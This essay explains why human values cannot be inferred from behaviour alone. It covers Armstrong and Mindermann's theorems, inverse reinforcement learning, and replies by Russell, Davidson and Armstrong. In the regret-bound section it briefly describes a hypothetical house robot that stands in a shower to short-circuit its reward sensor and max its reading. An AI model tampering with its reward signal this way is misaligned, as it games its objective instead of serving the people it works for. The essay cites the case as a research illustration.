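# Theory of mind and language models as answers to the impossibility of inferring human values

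## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Economics, psychology and artificial intelligence share the problem of working out what people want from what they do. To predict how drivers would respond to a lower car tax, an economist estimates how much they value a car from the cars they buy today. Engineers who build machines to act on people's behalf also need to infer what people want from their choices, because hardly anyone can write down everything they want in a form a machine could use. But people make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that one cannot separate people's mistakes from their wishes using behaviour alone. A common reply is that people do this every day, and a newer one is that language models have learned to do it from human writing.

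A man walks ten minutes to a corner shop, finds it closed and walks home. He may have wanted milk and wrongly believed that the shop was open, or he may have wanted the walk. Steinhardt and Evans use nearly the same case, with a café instead of a shop, to show what happens when a computer program assumes that people know everything relevant to their choices. The program assumes the man knew the shop was shut, so it rules out milk as his reason for going and infers that he likes walking.

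### Policy, planner, reward function

The man's *policy* is the rule for what he does in every situation. It covers this walk, and also what he would do in the rain, with a full fridge, or after a neighbour told him the shop was shut. His *reward function* describes what he wants by giving a numerical value to each action in each situation. On the milk reading, buying milk when he has none has a high value, and walking perhaps has a small negative value. On the other reading, the walking itself has the high value.

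A person's *planner* is the process, with all its biases and errors, that turns their reward function into a policy. If the man wanted milk, his planner failed because it worked from a false belief about opening hours, but if he wanted the walk, it worked perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann write the relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. A planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy are a *decomposition* of it. "Wants milk, has the hours wrong" and "wants a walk, makes no mistake" are both decompositions that fit this one walk equally well.

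Watching for longer helps an observer choose between these readings, but only if the observer already assumes that the man acts sensibly on what he knows. Under that assumption, the walk reading becomes less plausible if he stays at home whenever he knows that the shop is shut. The difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even though they give their imaginary observer the entire policy.

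Some wrong answers lose more value than others. *Regret* measures the value lost by acting on the wrong reward function instead of the right one. Say that milk is worth 1 to the man and a walk is worth nothing. A helper who infers that he wants a walk suggests a longer route by the river, which is worth 0 to him. A helper who infers that he wants milk looks up the opening hours and sends him to the supermarket, which is worth 1. The regret of the first helper's advice is 1 − 0 = 1. If the man had liked milk and walks about equally, the same wrong inference would have lost him almost nothing.

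### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train machines, the designer supplies a reward function and the machine finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The reward function for chess is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody knows what formula to write for scrambling an egg. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

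A typical method needs a list of the situations a person can be in, a list of the available actions, and a model of how each action changes the situation. It starts with a candidate reward function, computes what someone with that function would do, and adjusts the function until the computed behaviour matches the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. People never match the computed optimum exactly, so most methods assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the long-run value of the action and σ sets the amount of noise. If σ is 1 and a trip to the shop is worth 2 more than staying in, the man goes about seven times as often as he stays in. The formula does not fit a man who always misremembers closing time in the same way,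 because his errors are systematic rather than random.

The approach works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economists' and the computer scientists' methods, describes a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The system estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters, which captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application to a real-world problem.

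A simpler approach is to skip the reward function and train a machine to do whatever the person does in each situation, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. But a machine that copies behaviour also copies mistakes, so a robot that imitates the man walks to closed shops. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, cautions that imitation may work poorly when the expert's behaviour is suboptimal or inconsistent. It also describes how, even with a flawless expert, small copying errors lead the machine into situations the expert never encountered, where it has no example to follow and makes more mistakes.

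Copying also fails when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged "ants", then disabled two of each ant's legs. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while one with a reward function inferred in a form meant to carry over to new conditions developed a new crawling gait. The second ant had a goal and could search for another way to reach it. Armstrong and Mindermann give similar reasons for preferring a reward function: the machine may have to outperform people, work in new surroundings, or be interpretable.

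All of this holds only if the inferred reward function is correct. If a program watches the man and infers that he wants to walk to locked doors, it has treated his mistake as his goal. That may be worse than copying his behaviour, because a machine that plans better than he does will pursue the mistake more efficiently than he did.

### Ill-posed problems and how assumptions cure them

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a problem to be well-posed: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is *ill-posed*, meaning that its data do not fix a single, stable solution unless something is added.

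Deblurring a photograph is an example. Suppose the blur replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average, and one pair's average is 5. The original pixels might have been 5 and 5, 4 and 6, or 0 and 10. The average is the same in each case, so uniqueness fails. Stability fails for a gentler blur that only weakens fine detail. If the blur cuts the contrast of thin stripes to a hundredth, undoing it means multiplying that detail by a hundred, which also multiplies the speckle from the camera's sensor by a hundred. A tiny change in the data then produces a very different picture.

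The solution is to add an assumption, for instance that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Software can then penalise abrupt jumps and choose the smoothest picture that fits the blurred image. It now chooses 5 and 5, and it limits the speckle. Mathematicians call this regularisation. The assumption comes from general knowledge of photographs, not from the blurred image, and it gives the wrong answer wherever a real edge runs between two pixels.

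Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed in the same sense. Infinitely many reward functions fit an expert's behaviour, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out, and more demonstrations do not narrow them down to one. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward function of all zeros. Someone with this reward function has no reason to prefer one action to another, so anything they do counts as optimal.

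Inferred preferences may also be unstable, because models that predict behaviour almost equally well can give opposite accounts of what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal would predict all of them, but a minor error about how the task serves the goal could lower its accuracy below 99 per cent.

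Here too, researchers add assumptions. One approach is to fix the value of a single action in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which the researchers set the value of giving up on the story at zero so that they could work out the value of reading the next chapter. Rawat and Rust call this approach "far from innocuous", because if the fixed value is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Another approach is to observe the same person in two environments that respond differently enough to the same actions, which can identify the reward function up to an added constant. But that result assumes the observer already knows how the person turns wants into actions, and in the man's case the observer does not know this.

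The comparison with photography is limited because we can test a deblurring method by blurring a sharp picture and comparing the method's output with the original. We can't test an inferred reward function this way because, as Steinhardt and Evans stress, nobody ever observes reward functions directly. A bad assumption about people can therefore fit every recorded action and go unnoticed.

### What the everyday ability might prove

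*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and errors to others and use them to predict what they will do. A neighbour who sees the man rattle the shop door and turn back with an empty bag decides at once that he wanted to buy something and had the hours wrong. *Bayesian theory of mind* models treat this as probabilistic inference from actions to the beliefs and goals that would produce them. For each combination of belief and goal, the model multiplies how likely the combination was beforehand by how likely the action would be given that combination, then compares the products. Rawat and Rust trace the idea to work by Chris Baker and colleagues in 2009, who described understanding other people's actions as planning in reverse. Later versions let the modelled person act on false beliefs, which the shop case requires. The calculation needs a prior estimate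 of how often people forget opening hours and how often they walk to locked doors because they want to, so the neighbour, like the engineer, cannot infer what the man wanted from his actions alone.

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text, mostly written by people, to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. They then usually train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and gives useful replies.

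Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do what the neighbour does. They note that people routinely judge each other's preferences and irrationality, and that these judgements often agree. They explain this by saying that people must share priors "not learned from observations". They call these priors *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a goal or an error that cannot be learned by observing behaviour. Both sides therefore agree that people can do this, but they can still disagree about what follows. The fact that people can do it could be used to support at least three different claims.

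The boldest answer to the impossibility proof is that it is wrong. People's everyday success at inferring each other's goals would show this only if they relied on behaviour alone. If they bring assumptions of their own, their success is no counterexample, just as restoring a blurred photograph does not refute the claim that blurring destroys information.

Changing a machine's assumptions can sometimes greatly change what it infers about a person's wants, so regret may not stay small under every sensible assumption. The proof may therefore matter in practice even if it applies only to an observer with no assumptions, and no such observer exists. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. He may believe that it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want the side effects. A helper should correct him in the first case, hand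 him the right pill in the second and leave him alone in the third.

According to the last claim, the proof is correct and the choice of assumption matters a great deal, but people already make the assumption that is needed, and language models may have learned it from what people write. This is probably the most defensible of the three claims, and also the one that most needs evidence. Human judgements of error would have to be reasonably good and widely shared, and models would have to reproduce them in harder cases than that of the closed shop. Even then, a machine that judged mistakes exactly as people do would misjudge them wherever people do, which may or may not be good enough for its task.

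## The proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann's imaginary observer knows the man's whole policy, which no real observer does, so watching him for longer would teach it nothing. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the policy is compatible with every possible reward function, and that some of the most absurd decompositions are among the simplest. They conjecture that the sensible decomposition is not among the simplest.

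In the formal setting, there are finitely many situations and actions, the person always does the same thing in the same situation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, and most of the proof follows from this lack of restriction.

### Every reward function fits

Take a world with two situations, morning and afternoon, and two actions, drinking tea (a) and drinking coffee (b). The person always picks a. At least three decompositions produce this behaviour:

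| Planner | How it turns rewards into actions | Reward for a | Reward for b | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns "always a" for every reward function | 0 | 0 | Always a |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | +1 | −1 | Always a |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | +1 | Always a |

On the indifferent reading, the person wants nothing and drinks tea by rote. On the greedy reading, they like tea and get it. On the anti-greedy reading, they love coffee, dislike tea and always choose wrongly. Nothing they do in the morning or afternoon favours one reading over another. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same three pairs, except that their greedy reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Using +1 and −1 makes the losses easier to compute later.

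When the policy belongs to a real person, all three decompositions are degenerate, meaning that they fit the policy perfectly but no one would accept them. The greedy one sounds implausible when the man walks to the closed shop, although it sounds like common sense in a world this small. It gives each of his actions the top reward simply because he took it, which implies that he wanted to walk to a locked door, rattle it and go home without milk.

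Theorem 1 is the general result that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, takes one line. It uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function will make it do so. An observer can therefore assume a person wants anything at all and find errors that explain their behaviour, or start from a view of the person's errors and find wants that explain it.

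Probability does not get around this. To work out how likely a reward function R is, given a policy π, the observer has to compute

P(R | π) = Σ P(R | π, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. The term P(p) is how likely it was, before anyone looked at the behaviour, that the person had that planner. The policy does not supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

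Opposite desires can also produce the same action in more realistic cases. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings and tens, which loses only if Bob has the other two tens, and he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is strong. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and expect to lose because he seems confident. For this one decision, her two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

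Armstrong and Mindermann accept that looking inside Alice's head might settle whether she was computing odds or reading Bob. But her policy does not contain this evidence of how she reached her decision, and the evidence would help only someone who already knew what the parts of her thinking stood for. One could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but they add that drawing a conclusion from this already requires many normative assumptions.

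### What the wrong choice costs

The three tea-drinking decompositions make identical predictions, but a machine that serves the drinks would act differently under each. Suppose the true reward function is R, with +1 for a (tea) and −1 for b (coffee), and the machine serves ten drinks. If it optimises R, it serves tea each time and collects 10, for a regret of zero. If it optimises −R, it serves coffee each time and collects −10, for a regret of 20, the largest possible. If it settles on the zero reward function, it has no reason to prefer either drink. Choosing by coin toss would collect about 0, for a regret of about 10.

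Armstrong and Mindermann then ask how well a machine can limit its losses when it does not know which reward function is true. A policy's worst-case regret is the most it could lose across all possible reward functions. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy. In the tea world the largest possible regret is 20, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 10.

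The argument pairs R with −R. If the machine's policy collects v over the ten steps when R is true, it collects −v when −R is true. The best possible total is 10 in either case, so the two regrets are 10 − v and 10 + v. They add to 20 whatever v is, so at least one must be 10 or more. The general proof replaces 20 with the sum of the best attainable values under R and under −R, for whichever R makes that sum largest. By Theorem 1, both reward functions are compatible with the observed policy, so observation rules out neither.

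A machine that tosses a coin before serving each drink has a worst-case expected regret of exactly 10, even if it knows nothing about the person. A machine that knows the person's complete policy but makes no assumptions can guarantee no better result. If it commits to R instead of tossing a coin, it risks losing the full 20.

This bound has a precedent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). Their machine receives a reward signal directly, but a fault may have corrupted it. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. For every world the robot might be in, they construct a twin where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different fault keeps the sensor readings identical. Over t steps, the robot's true rewards in the two worlds add up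 to t, so it cannot do well in both. The robot cannot tell from its readings whether the shower reading is false, or whether the reading for baking cakes is false and the shower is the better choice.

Everitt and colleagues call the result "not surprising", because if any fault is possible, the readings have no connection with the truth. They treat it as a reason to specify how the readings and the truth are related. One of the three referees who reviewed Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS 2018 saw little novelty in its version of the bound. The referee argued that the planner plays the same role as the sensor fault, so adapting the theorem had taken little work, and that the paper should emphasise simplicity instead.

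That seems a fair judgement of novelty. It also helps in reading the bound, which is a worst case over every reward function, including ones that nobody would take seriously. The possibility that a tea-drinker loves coffee but fails to get it every day of their life counts as much as the possibility that they like tea. Most people would rightly reject the first explanation at once, but they can't do so from the behaviour alone. They have to add an assumption about what errors people make.

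### Why more environments do not help

Watching a person in more environments removes part of the older ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divided the ambiguity into two kinds, one of which they called representational. If four places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to someone, that person behaves in any environment exactly as if the places were worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless because only the units differ, as with dollars and cents.

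Amin and Singh called the other kind of ambiguity experimental. If the only road to the shop runs through a park and a man takes it every morning, he may want the shop or the park. An observer who can build a second road that avoids the park will find out which. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set up any environment needs only a few well-chosen ones to eliminate this ambiguity.

None of Amin and Singh's experiments rules out a constant reward function, such as one that is zero everywhere. They therefore count a method as successful if it finds the right reward function whenever that function is not constant, and they let it return anything when it is.

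But they also assume that the person acts optimally in every environment, and Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. If the man takes the new road, an observer who thinks he is rational concludes that he wanted the shop, but one who allows for errors can say that he wants the park and keeps taking the wrong turning. Adding a third road or a signpost will not settle the question. Each new environment adds entries to the man's policy, but Theorem 1 still applies, because there is always a planner that returns the longer policy. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore say that no number of environments can resolve the ambiguity they describe, unlike those already known.

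### Three absurd answers that are also short

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists discard most of them by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a preference for simplicity is usually enough to get around theorems of this type. Introducing a repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah considers whether a machine could learn a person's wants and errors together by choosing the simplest combination that matches the behaviour, and answers that it could not "without more assumptions."

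Armstrong and Mindermann define "simplest" precisely using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A one-line program can print a million copies of the letter "a", but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to list them.

The length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single keystroke stands for the sensible decomposition of human behaviour, which would make that decomposition very simple. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "reasonable" languages, in which it is easy to apply a planner to a reward function, to turn a policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair, and to put a minus sign in front of a planner and its reward function. If each of these operations adds at most c bits to a program, the language is c-reasonable.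 In an ordinary programming language, each takes a few lines.

Proposition 7 places the three degenerate pairs among the simplest decompositions of the policy. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Let K be the length of the shortest program for any decomposition of the policy, sensible or not.
2. Applying that decomposition's planner to its reward function produces the policy. So there is a program for the policy of length K + c at most.
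3. One more operation turns the policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair, each of length K + 2c at most.
4. Adding minus signs to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair, of length K + 3c at most.

A program that specifies what a human would do in every situation must be enormous, so an extra 3c bits is probably a tiny fraction of its length. Any decomposition has to contain the policy in some form, and the degenerate ones contain little else.

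Proposition 8 concerns the sensible decomposition, (p, R). Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, so (−p, −R) fits the behaviour equally well. In the sensible account, the man at the closed shop wants milk and has the hours wrong. In the flipped account, he dreads milk but plans to bring about what he dreads, and he avoids it only because he has the hours wrong. The flipped account needs only the extra minus signs, so the lengths of the two programs differ by at most c.

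A strict simplicity rule would still favour one of the two theories, since under the usual version each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. But which is shorter could depend on whether the language's designers found it more natural to maximise rewards or minimise costs. Nobody would want a machine to decide on that basis whether a man likes or hates milk.

Different physical theories can also fit the same observations, but this does no practical harm. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would send it. No observation could tell the two theories apart, but an engineer would calculate the same orbits with either. The choice between two reward functions that predict the same human behaviour does matter, because a machine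 that maximises one may do the opposite of a machine that maximises the other.

The discussion beneath *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee every morning. A machine might infer that she would rather not, and that the habit is a failing it should help her overcome. By the same reasoning, because people who try heroin go on to want it, the machine might infer that her failing is never having tried it. Both inferences are consistent with everything she does.

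### Counting the running time

The greedy pair is slow, a weakness that program length does not measure. To choose among a thousand actions, the greedy planner computes a thousand rewards. For each one, the reward function runs the whole policy again to check whether the person takes that action. A sensible decomposition might need far less computation, so perhaps a measure that counted time as well as length would rank it higher.

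Armstrong and Mindermann try two such measures in an appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither affects the indifferent pair, whose planner ignores the reward function and runs the policy once.

For the greedy pair, the proof needs a planner that can read the reward function's program code as well as the values it returns. The planner first checks whether the code has the form "run this policy, then give 1 if the action matches and 0 if it does not". If so, it runs the policy once and outputs the result. Otherwise, it compares the rewards as before. This shortcut doesn't change the planner's output, but the pair now takes barely longer to run than the policy alone. The same shortcut speeds up the anti-greedy pair. So the result holds outright for the indifferent pair, but for the other two it depends on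 allowing planners to read code, and Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

They also consider some cruder repairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails to exclude the greedy pair for the same reason. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them. In the tea world, for example, the person could be indifferent in the morning and greedy in the afternoon. Armstrong and Mindermann do not show that such a mixture is the simplest pair the rule allows, but they see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler.

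### Where proof gives way to conjecture

Nothing so far shows that the sensible decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones. If it were the shortest, Occam's razor would select it. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is much longer than the shortest, but they state this as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and support it with qualitative arguments in Section 6.

The main idea is that a sensible account of a person contains information that the policy lacks. One example is the immediate reward of the person's action minus that of the best available action, calculated for each situation. This difference is zero everywhere under the greedy and indifferent pairs, and the same negative number everywhere under the anti-greedy pair (−2 in the tea world). Under a sensible account it varies between situations, because people make particular mistakes at particular moments and because they plan ahead,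 accepting a dull walk now to get milk later. A program for the sensible decomposition has to be long enough to generate this pattern as well as the policy.

It would not need to be longer if there were a short way to calculate the pattern from the policy, but finding one looks difficult. People will offer more for a bottle of wine after seeing an unrelated high number, which psychologists class as a bias called anchoring. People will also pay more for chocolate that tastes better, which nobody calls a bias. In the policy, both are cases in which the price someone will pay changes with the circumstances.

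Armstrong and Mindermann originally presented this as a theorem, with the difficult step as an assumption. They assumed that writing the policy and the pattern of shortfalls together takes over 5C more bits than writing the policy alone, where C is a constant that covers the basic operations. The referee who found little new in the regret bound also objected to this assumption, because the paper did not justify it, the 5 seemed to have been chosen to make the proof work, and C might be large. A large C would also weaken the result about the degenerate pairs, because the number of programs within a few C of the shortest grows exponentially with C. The referee found the reply to the first objection convincing and raised the paper's score, but still wanted more rigorous support for the central claim, which they expected to hold. The published version more accurately calls the claim a conjecture.

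The argument has a gap. Human behaviour is complicated, so any sensible account of it will be long, but that account may not be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. Brains may work by holding something like goals and pursuing them with characteristic errors. In that case, the shortest program for a person's policy might itself contain those goals and errors, and the degenerate pairs, which are built by wrapping the policy, would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. No one has ruled this out. No one has produced such a program either, but that is only weak evidence against it, because no one has a short program for human behaviour of any kind.

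Even if Conjecture 9 were false, the sensible decomposition would be only slightly simpler than the alternatives. It could be at most 3c bits shorter than the degenerate pairs (Proposition 7) and at most c bits shorter than its own negative (Proposition 8). A different reasonable language could reverse either result. Refuting the conjecture would therefore make Occam's razor sufficient only for someone who could also say which language to use.

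Another referee complained that Armstrong and Mindermann made strong claims about human irrationality without studying any people, and added that existing methods perform well enough in practice even though they don't guarantee the true reward function. They do perform well where people are good at the task, as most drivers are at choosing a route, and where the assumption of noisy rationality is therefore close to the truth. The theorems hold for every policy, so no experiment on people could overturn them. Experiments might provide evidence against Conjecture 9, though, if psychologists found a compact model that predicted what people do and divided naturally into what they want and how they go wrong.

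## The reply that people infer each other's goals every day

Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, agrees that people are not perfectly rational, but he doesn't think this makes it impossible to learn what they want from what they do. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he explained why with a story about Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion of the 1990s.

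Russell said it is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game, but that his decision-making was so thoroughly reversed that he kept playing the best move. Kasparov seemed to want to win, since he jumped up and down when he won and was angry with himself when he lost. But his displays of emotion would be reversed too, so that he was miserable about winning, tried to show it, and ended up smiling. This is the sign-flipped decomposition of Proposition 8, and it fits all of Kasparov's behavior.

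Russell answers by looking at easy decisions. If a chess player keeps working his way to positions where he can checkmate in one move, and resigns every time, Russell thinks it makes no sense to say that he wants to win. Similarly, he says it would be "just daft" to claim that someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the coal and is too stupid to pick it. Both judgements assume what Russell calls *minimal rationality*, which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. An observer can work from these easy cases to harder ones.

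The assumption must also be weak enough to allow for mistakes. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, made losing moves, and an observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell's explanation is that Lee could not calculate the winning moves. Minimal rationality allows for this because a winning move against AlphaGo is not an obvious choice, but it still excludes the reversed Kasparov.

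### What the word "preference" requires

Russell objects that the reversed reading makes the word "preference" meaningless. If someone can want to win and yet resign whenever he is about to win, then what he wants has no connection with what he does.

This is a good argument, but it concerns how people use a word, which nobody learns from watching Kasparov play. Anyone who accepts it interprets his moves using a rule about what can count as a goal, and that rule is a normative assumption. So Russell can be right about the meaning of "preference" without contradicting Armstrong and Mindermann.

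Russell traces the reversed reading to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, and says Davidson called it radical interpretation. But Davidson used the term for something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, radical interpretation means interpreting a speaker "from scratch", without already knowing what the speaker believes or what the speaker's words mean. This is difficult because the interpreter has only one kind of evidence for both the beliefs and the meanings, and needs to know each to work out the other.

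Donald Davidson (1974) gives an example in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. A ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) He may have mistaken one boat for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If he sees well and has a clear view, Davidson finds the second explanation more plausible. Your companion's remark depends on both his beliefs and what he means by his words, and you can keep almost any view of one by adjusting your view of the other. A policy depends on a planner and a reward function in much the same way.

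Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*: an interpreter must assume that other people are right about most things. He wrote that charity is "forced on us", because an interpreter who does not assume a large measure of agreement cannot begin. People can still make errors that the interpreter can explain, such as misidentifying a ketch in bad light. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* adds that the assumption of rationality is not an empirical hypothesis about the speaker, because if the speaker's behaviour had too little consistency, there would be nothing to interpret.

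So Davidson is on Russell's side, since the principle of charity rules out a Kasparov who is wrong about how to get what he wants at every move of every game. But Davidson also supports Armstrong and Mindermann on the point they care about most, because he holds that interpretation cannot begin without assuming a great deal about the other person. And his argument for making that assumption applies to someone who is trying to understand another person. A program that searches for planners and reward functions to fit a policy is not trying to understand anyone, and it will return the reversed Kasparov unless its designers prevent it.

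### Where the 98 per cent comes from

Some arithmetic on the coal and the $1,000 bill shows how much work the assumption does. Suppose an observer gives even odds to a stranger's wanting the money or the coal. The observer also thinks it 98 per cent likely that the stranger has a competent planner, which picks whatever she wants, and 2 per cent likely that she has a reversed planner, which picks the opposite. There are four combinations:

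| She wants | Her planner | Probability beforehand | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Competent | 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 | The bill |
| Money | Reversed | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | The coal |
| Coal | Competent | 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 | The coal |
| Coal | Reversed | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | The bill |

She takes the bill. That eliminates the two middle rows and leaves 0.49 for "wants money" against 0.01 for "wants coal". The probability that she wants money is now 0.49 ÷ 0.50, or 98 per cent.

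If the observer repeats the offer a hundred times and she takes the bill every time, the probability is still 98 per cent. Under both remaining rows she would certainly take the bill each time, so her choices cannot favour either row. The 98 per cent is the probability that the observer gave the planner at the start. An observer who started with 60 per cent would end with 60 per cent, and one who thought that 98 per cent of people choose backwards would conclude from the same behaviour that she almost certainly wants coal.

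Watching other people does not supply the missing figure, because the same count fits two explanations. If nearly everyone takes the bill, then either nearly everyone wants money and chooses competently, or nearly everyone wants coal and chooses the opposite of what they want.

This is easy to miss because repeated choices do help under noisy rationality. Suppose the observer is sure that everyone's planner is competent but thinks it slips at random 2 per cent of the time. One choice of the bill again gives odds of 49 to 1 that she wants money. A second raises the odds to 2,401 to 1, and a third to more than 117,000 to 1. The choices seem to prove that she wants money only because the observer has assumed that errors are not systematic, which gives the reversed planner a probability of zero before the first offer. Russell's argument about meaning also rules out the reversed planner. If a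 reversed preference is not a preference at all, the two rows with a reversed planner drop out of the table and one choice is enough.

### Why people's assumptions agree

If everyone brings assumptions like these, it is odd that everyone brings roughly the same ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share priors but do not explain in the paper where these come from.

Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* (2019) gives an evolutionary explanation for why people tend to agree in their judgments of each other. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, he is probably angry with you. If somebody is drunk, she is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Most people, including the people described, accept both statements without needing a brain scan. Armstrong's explanation is that natural selection tends to reuse existing mental machinery. People all assess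 each other with the same type of machinery, and it tends to be the machinery they use to assess themselves. A person's view of himself therefore tends to match other people's views of him, although Armstrong grants that the match varies between cultures and individuals, and even within one person.

Armstrong then turns the explanation into an explicit normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that person's actual preferences and rationality. This goes much further than minimal rationality. It covers anger, drunkenness and trust as well as obvious choices, and it would let a machine use human judgements as evidence. The assumption is also modest, because it doesn't require those judgements to be correct.

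Shared machinery would explain why people agree about each other's goals without showing that they are right. If everyone's machinery had the same fault, everyone would make the same mistake, and everyone else would seem to confirm it. In the essay, Armstrong assumes that these judgements carry information and offers no experiment to test this.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed something similar in *Radical Interpretation PS*, a postscript to his essay on Davidson's problem. Lewis's imaginary subject, Karl, may want fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire. If Karl is human, we should find the interpretation that best fits humans in general, then ask whether Karl is in the state that counts as wanting fame in them. This helps with an eccentric individual but not with the species, because a policy for the whole species can be split up in as many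 ways as a policy for Karl.

A reader who commented on *Humans interpreting humans* considered an observer who lacks the human machinery for inferring goals. Two people in a quarrel both know that one of them is angry, but a non-human observer might take the same behaviour for a friend's passing tantrum, a commitment to kill, a joke, a piece of theatre or an act of war. The reader also saw grounds for hope, because people evolved to display their goals to each other as well as to read them, and displayed goals may be easier for an outsider to reconstruct.

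Researchers already rely on a shared theory of mind, often without saying so. Armstrong describes how they choose scenarios and adjust their models until the simulated agent behaves in a recognisably human way. For instance, they may assume that the agent is almost rational when it has few actions to choose from but not when it has many, which is close to minimal rationality. Armstrong does not object to these choices, but he wants researchers to acknowledge that they are projecting their own judgements of rationality onto the agent.

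### A fact about a person, or a way of seeing one

A commenter called Veedrac made a sharper objection to the proof. Armstrong had shown that simplicity cannot distinguish a planner and reward function from their negatives, but this does not rule out using simplicity to distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome with perfectly reversed competence. The two people would have different brains, and one brain might be simpler than the other.

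Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because people instinctively adopt much the same interpretation of each other. He compared this with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. To take that stance towards a chess computer, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its position and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. The stance is useful because it predicts moves, whether or not the computer really wants anything.

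Armstrong thinks that looking for a person's preferences in order to satisfy them is different from predicting his behavior. Success at prediction cannot guide the search, because the greedy, indifferent and reversed accounts of a person all predict equally well. But this seems to conflict with experience, since people predict each other better when they ask what the other person wants and where he tends to go wrong.

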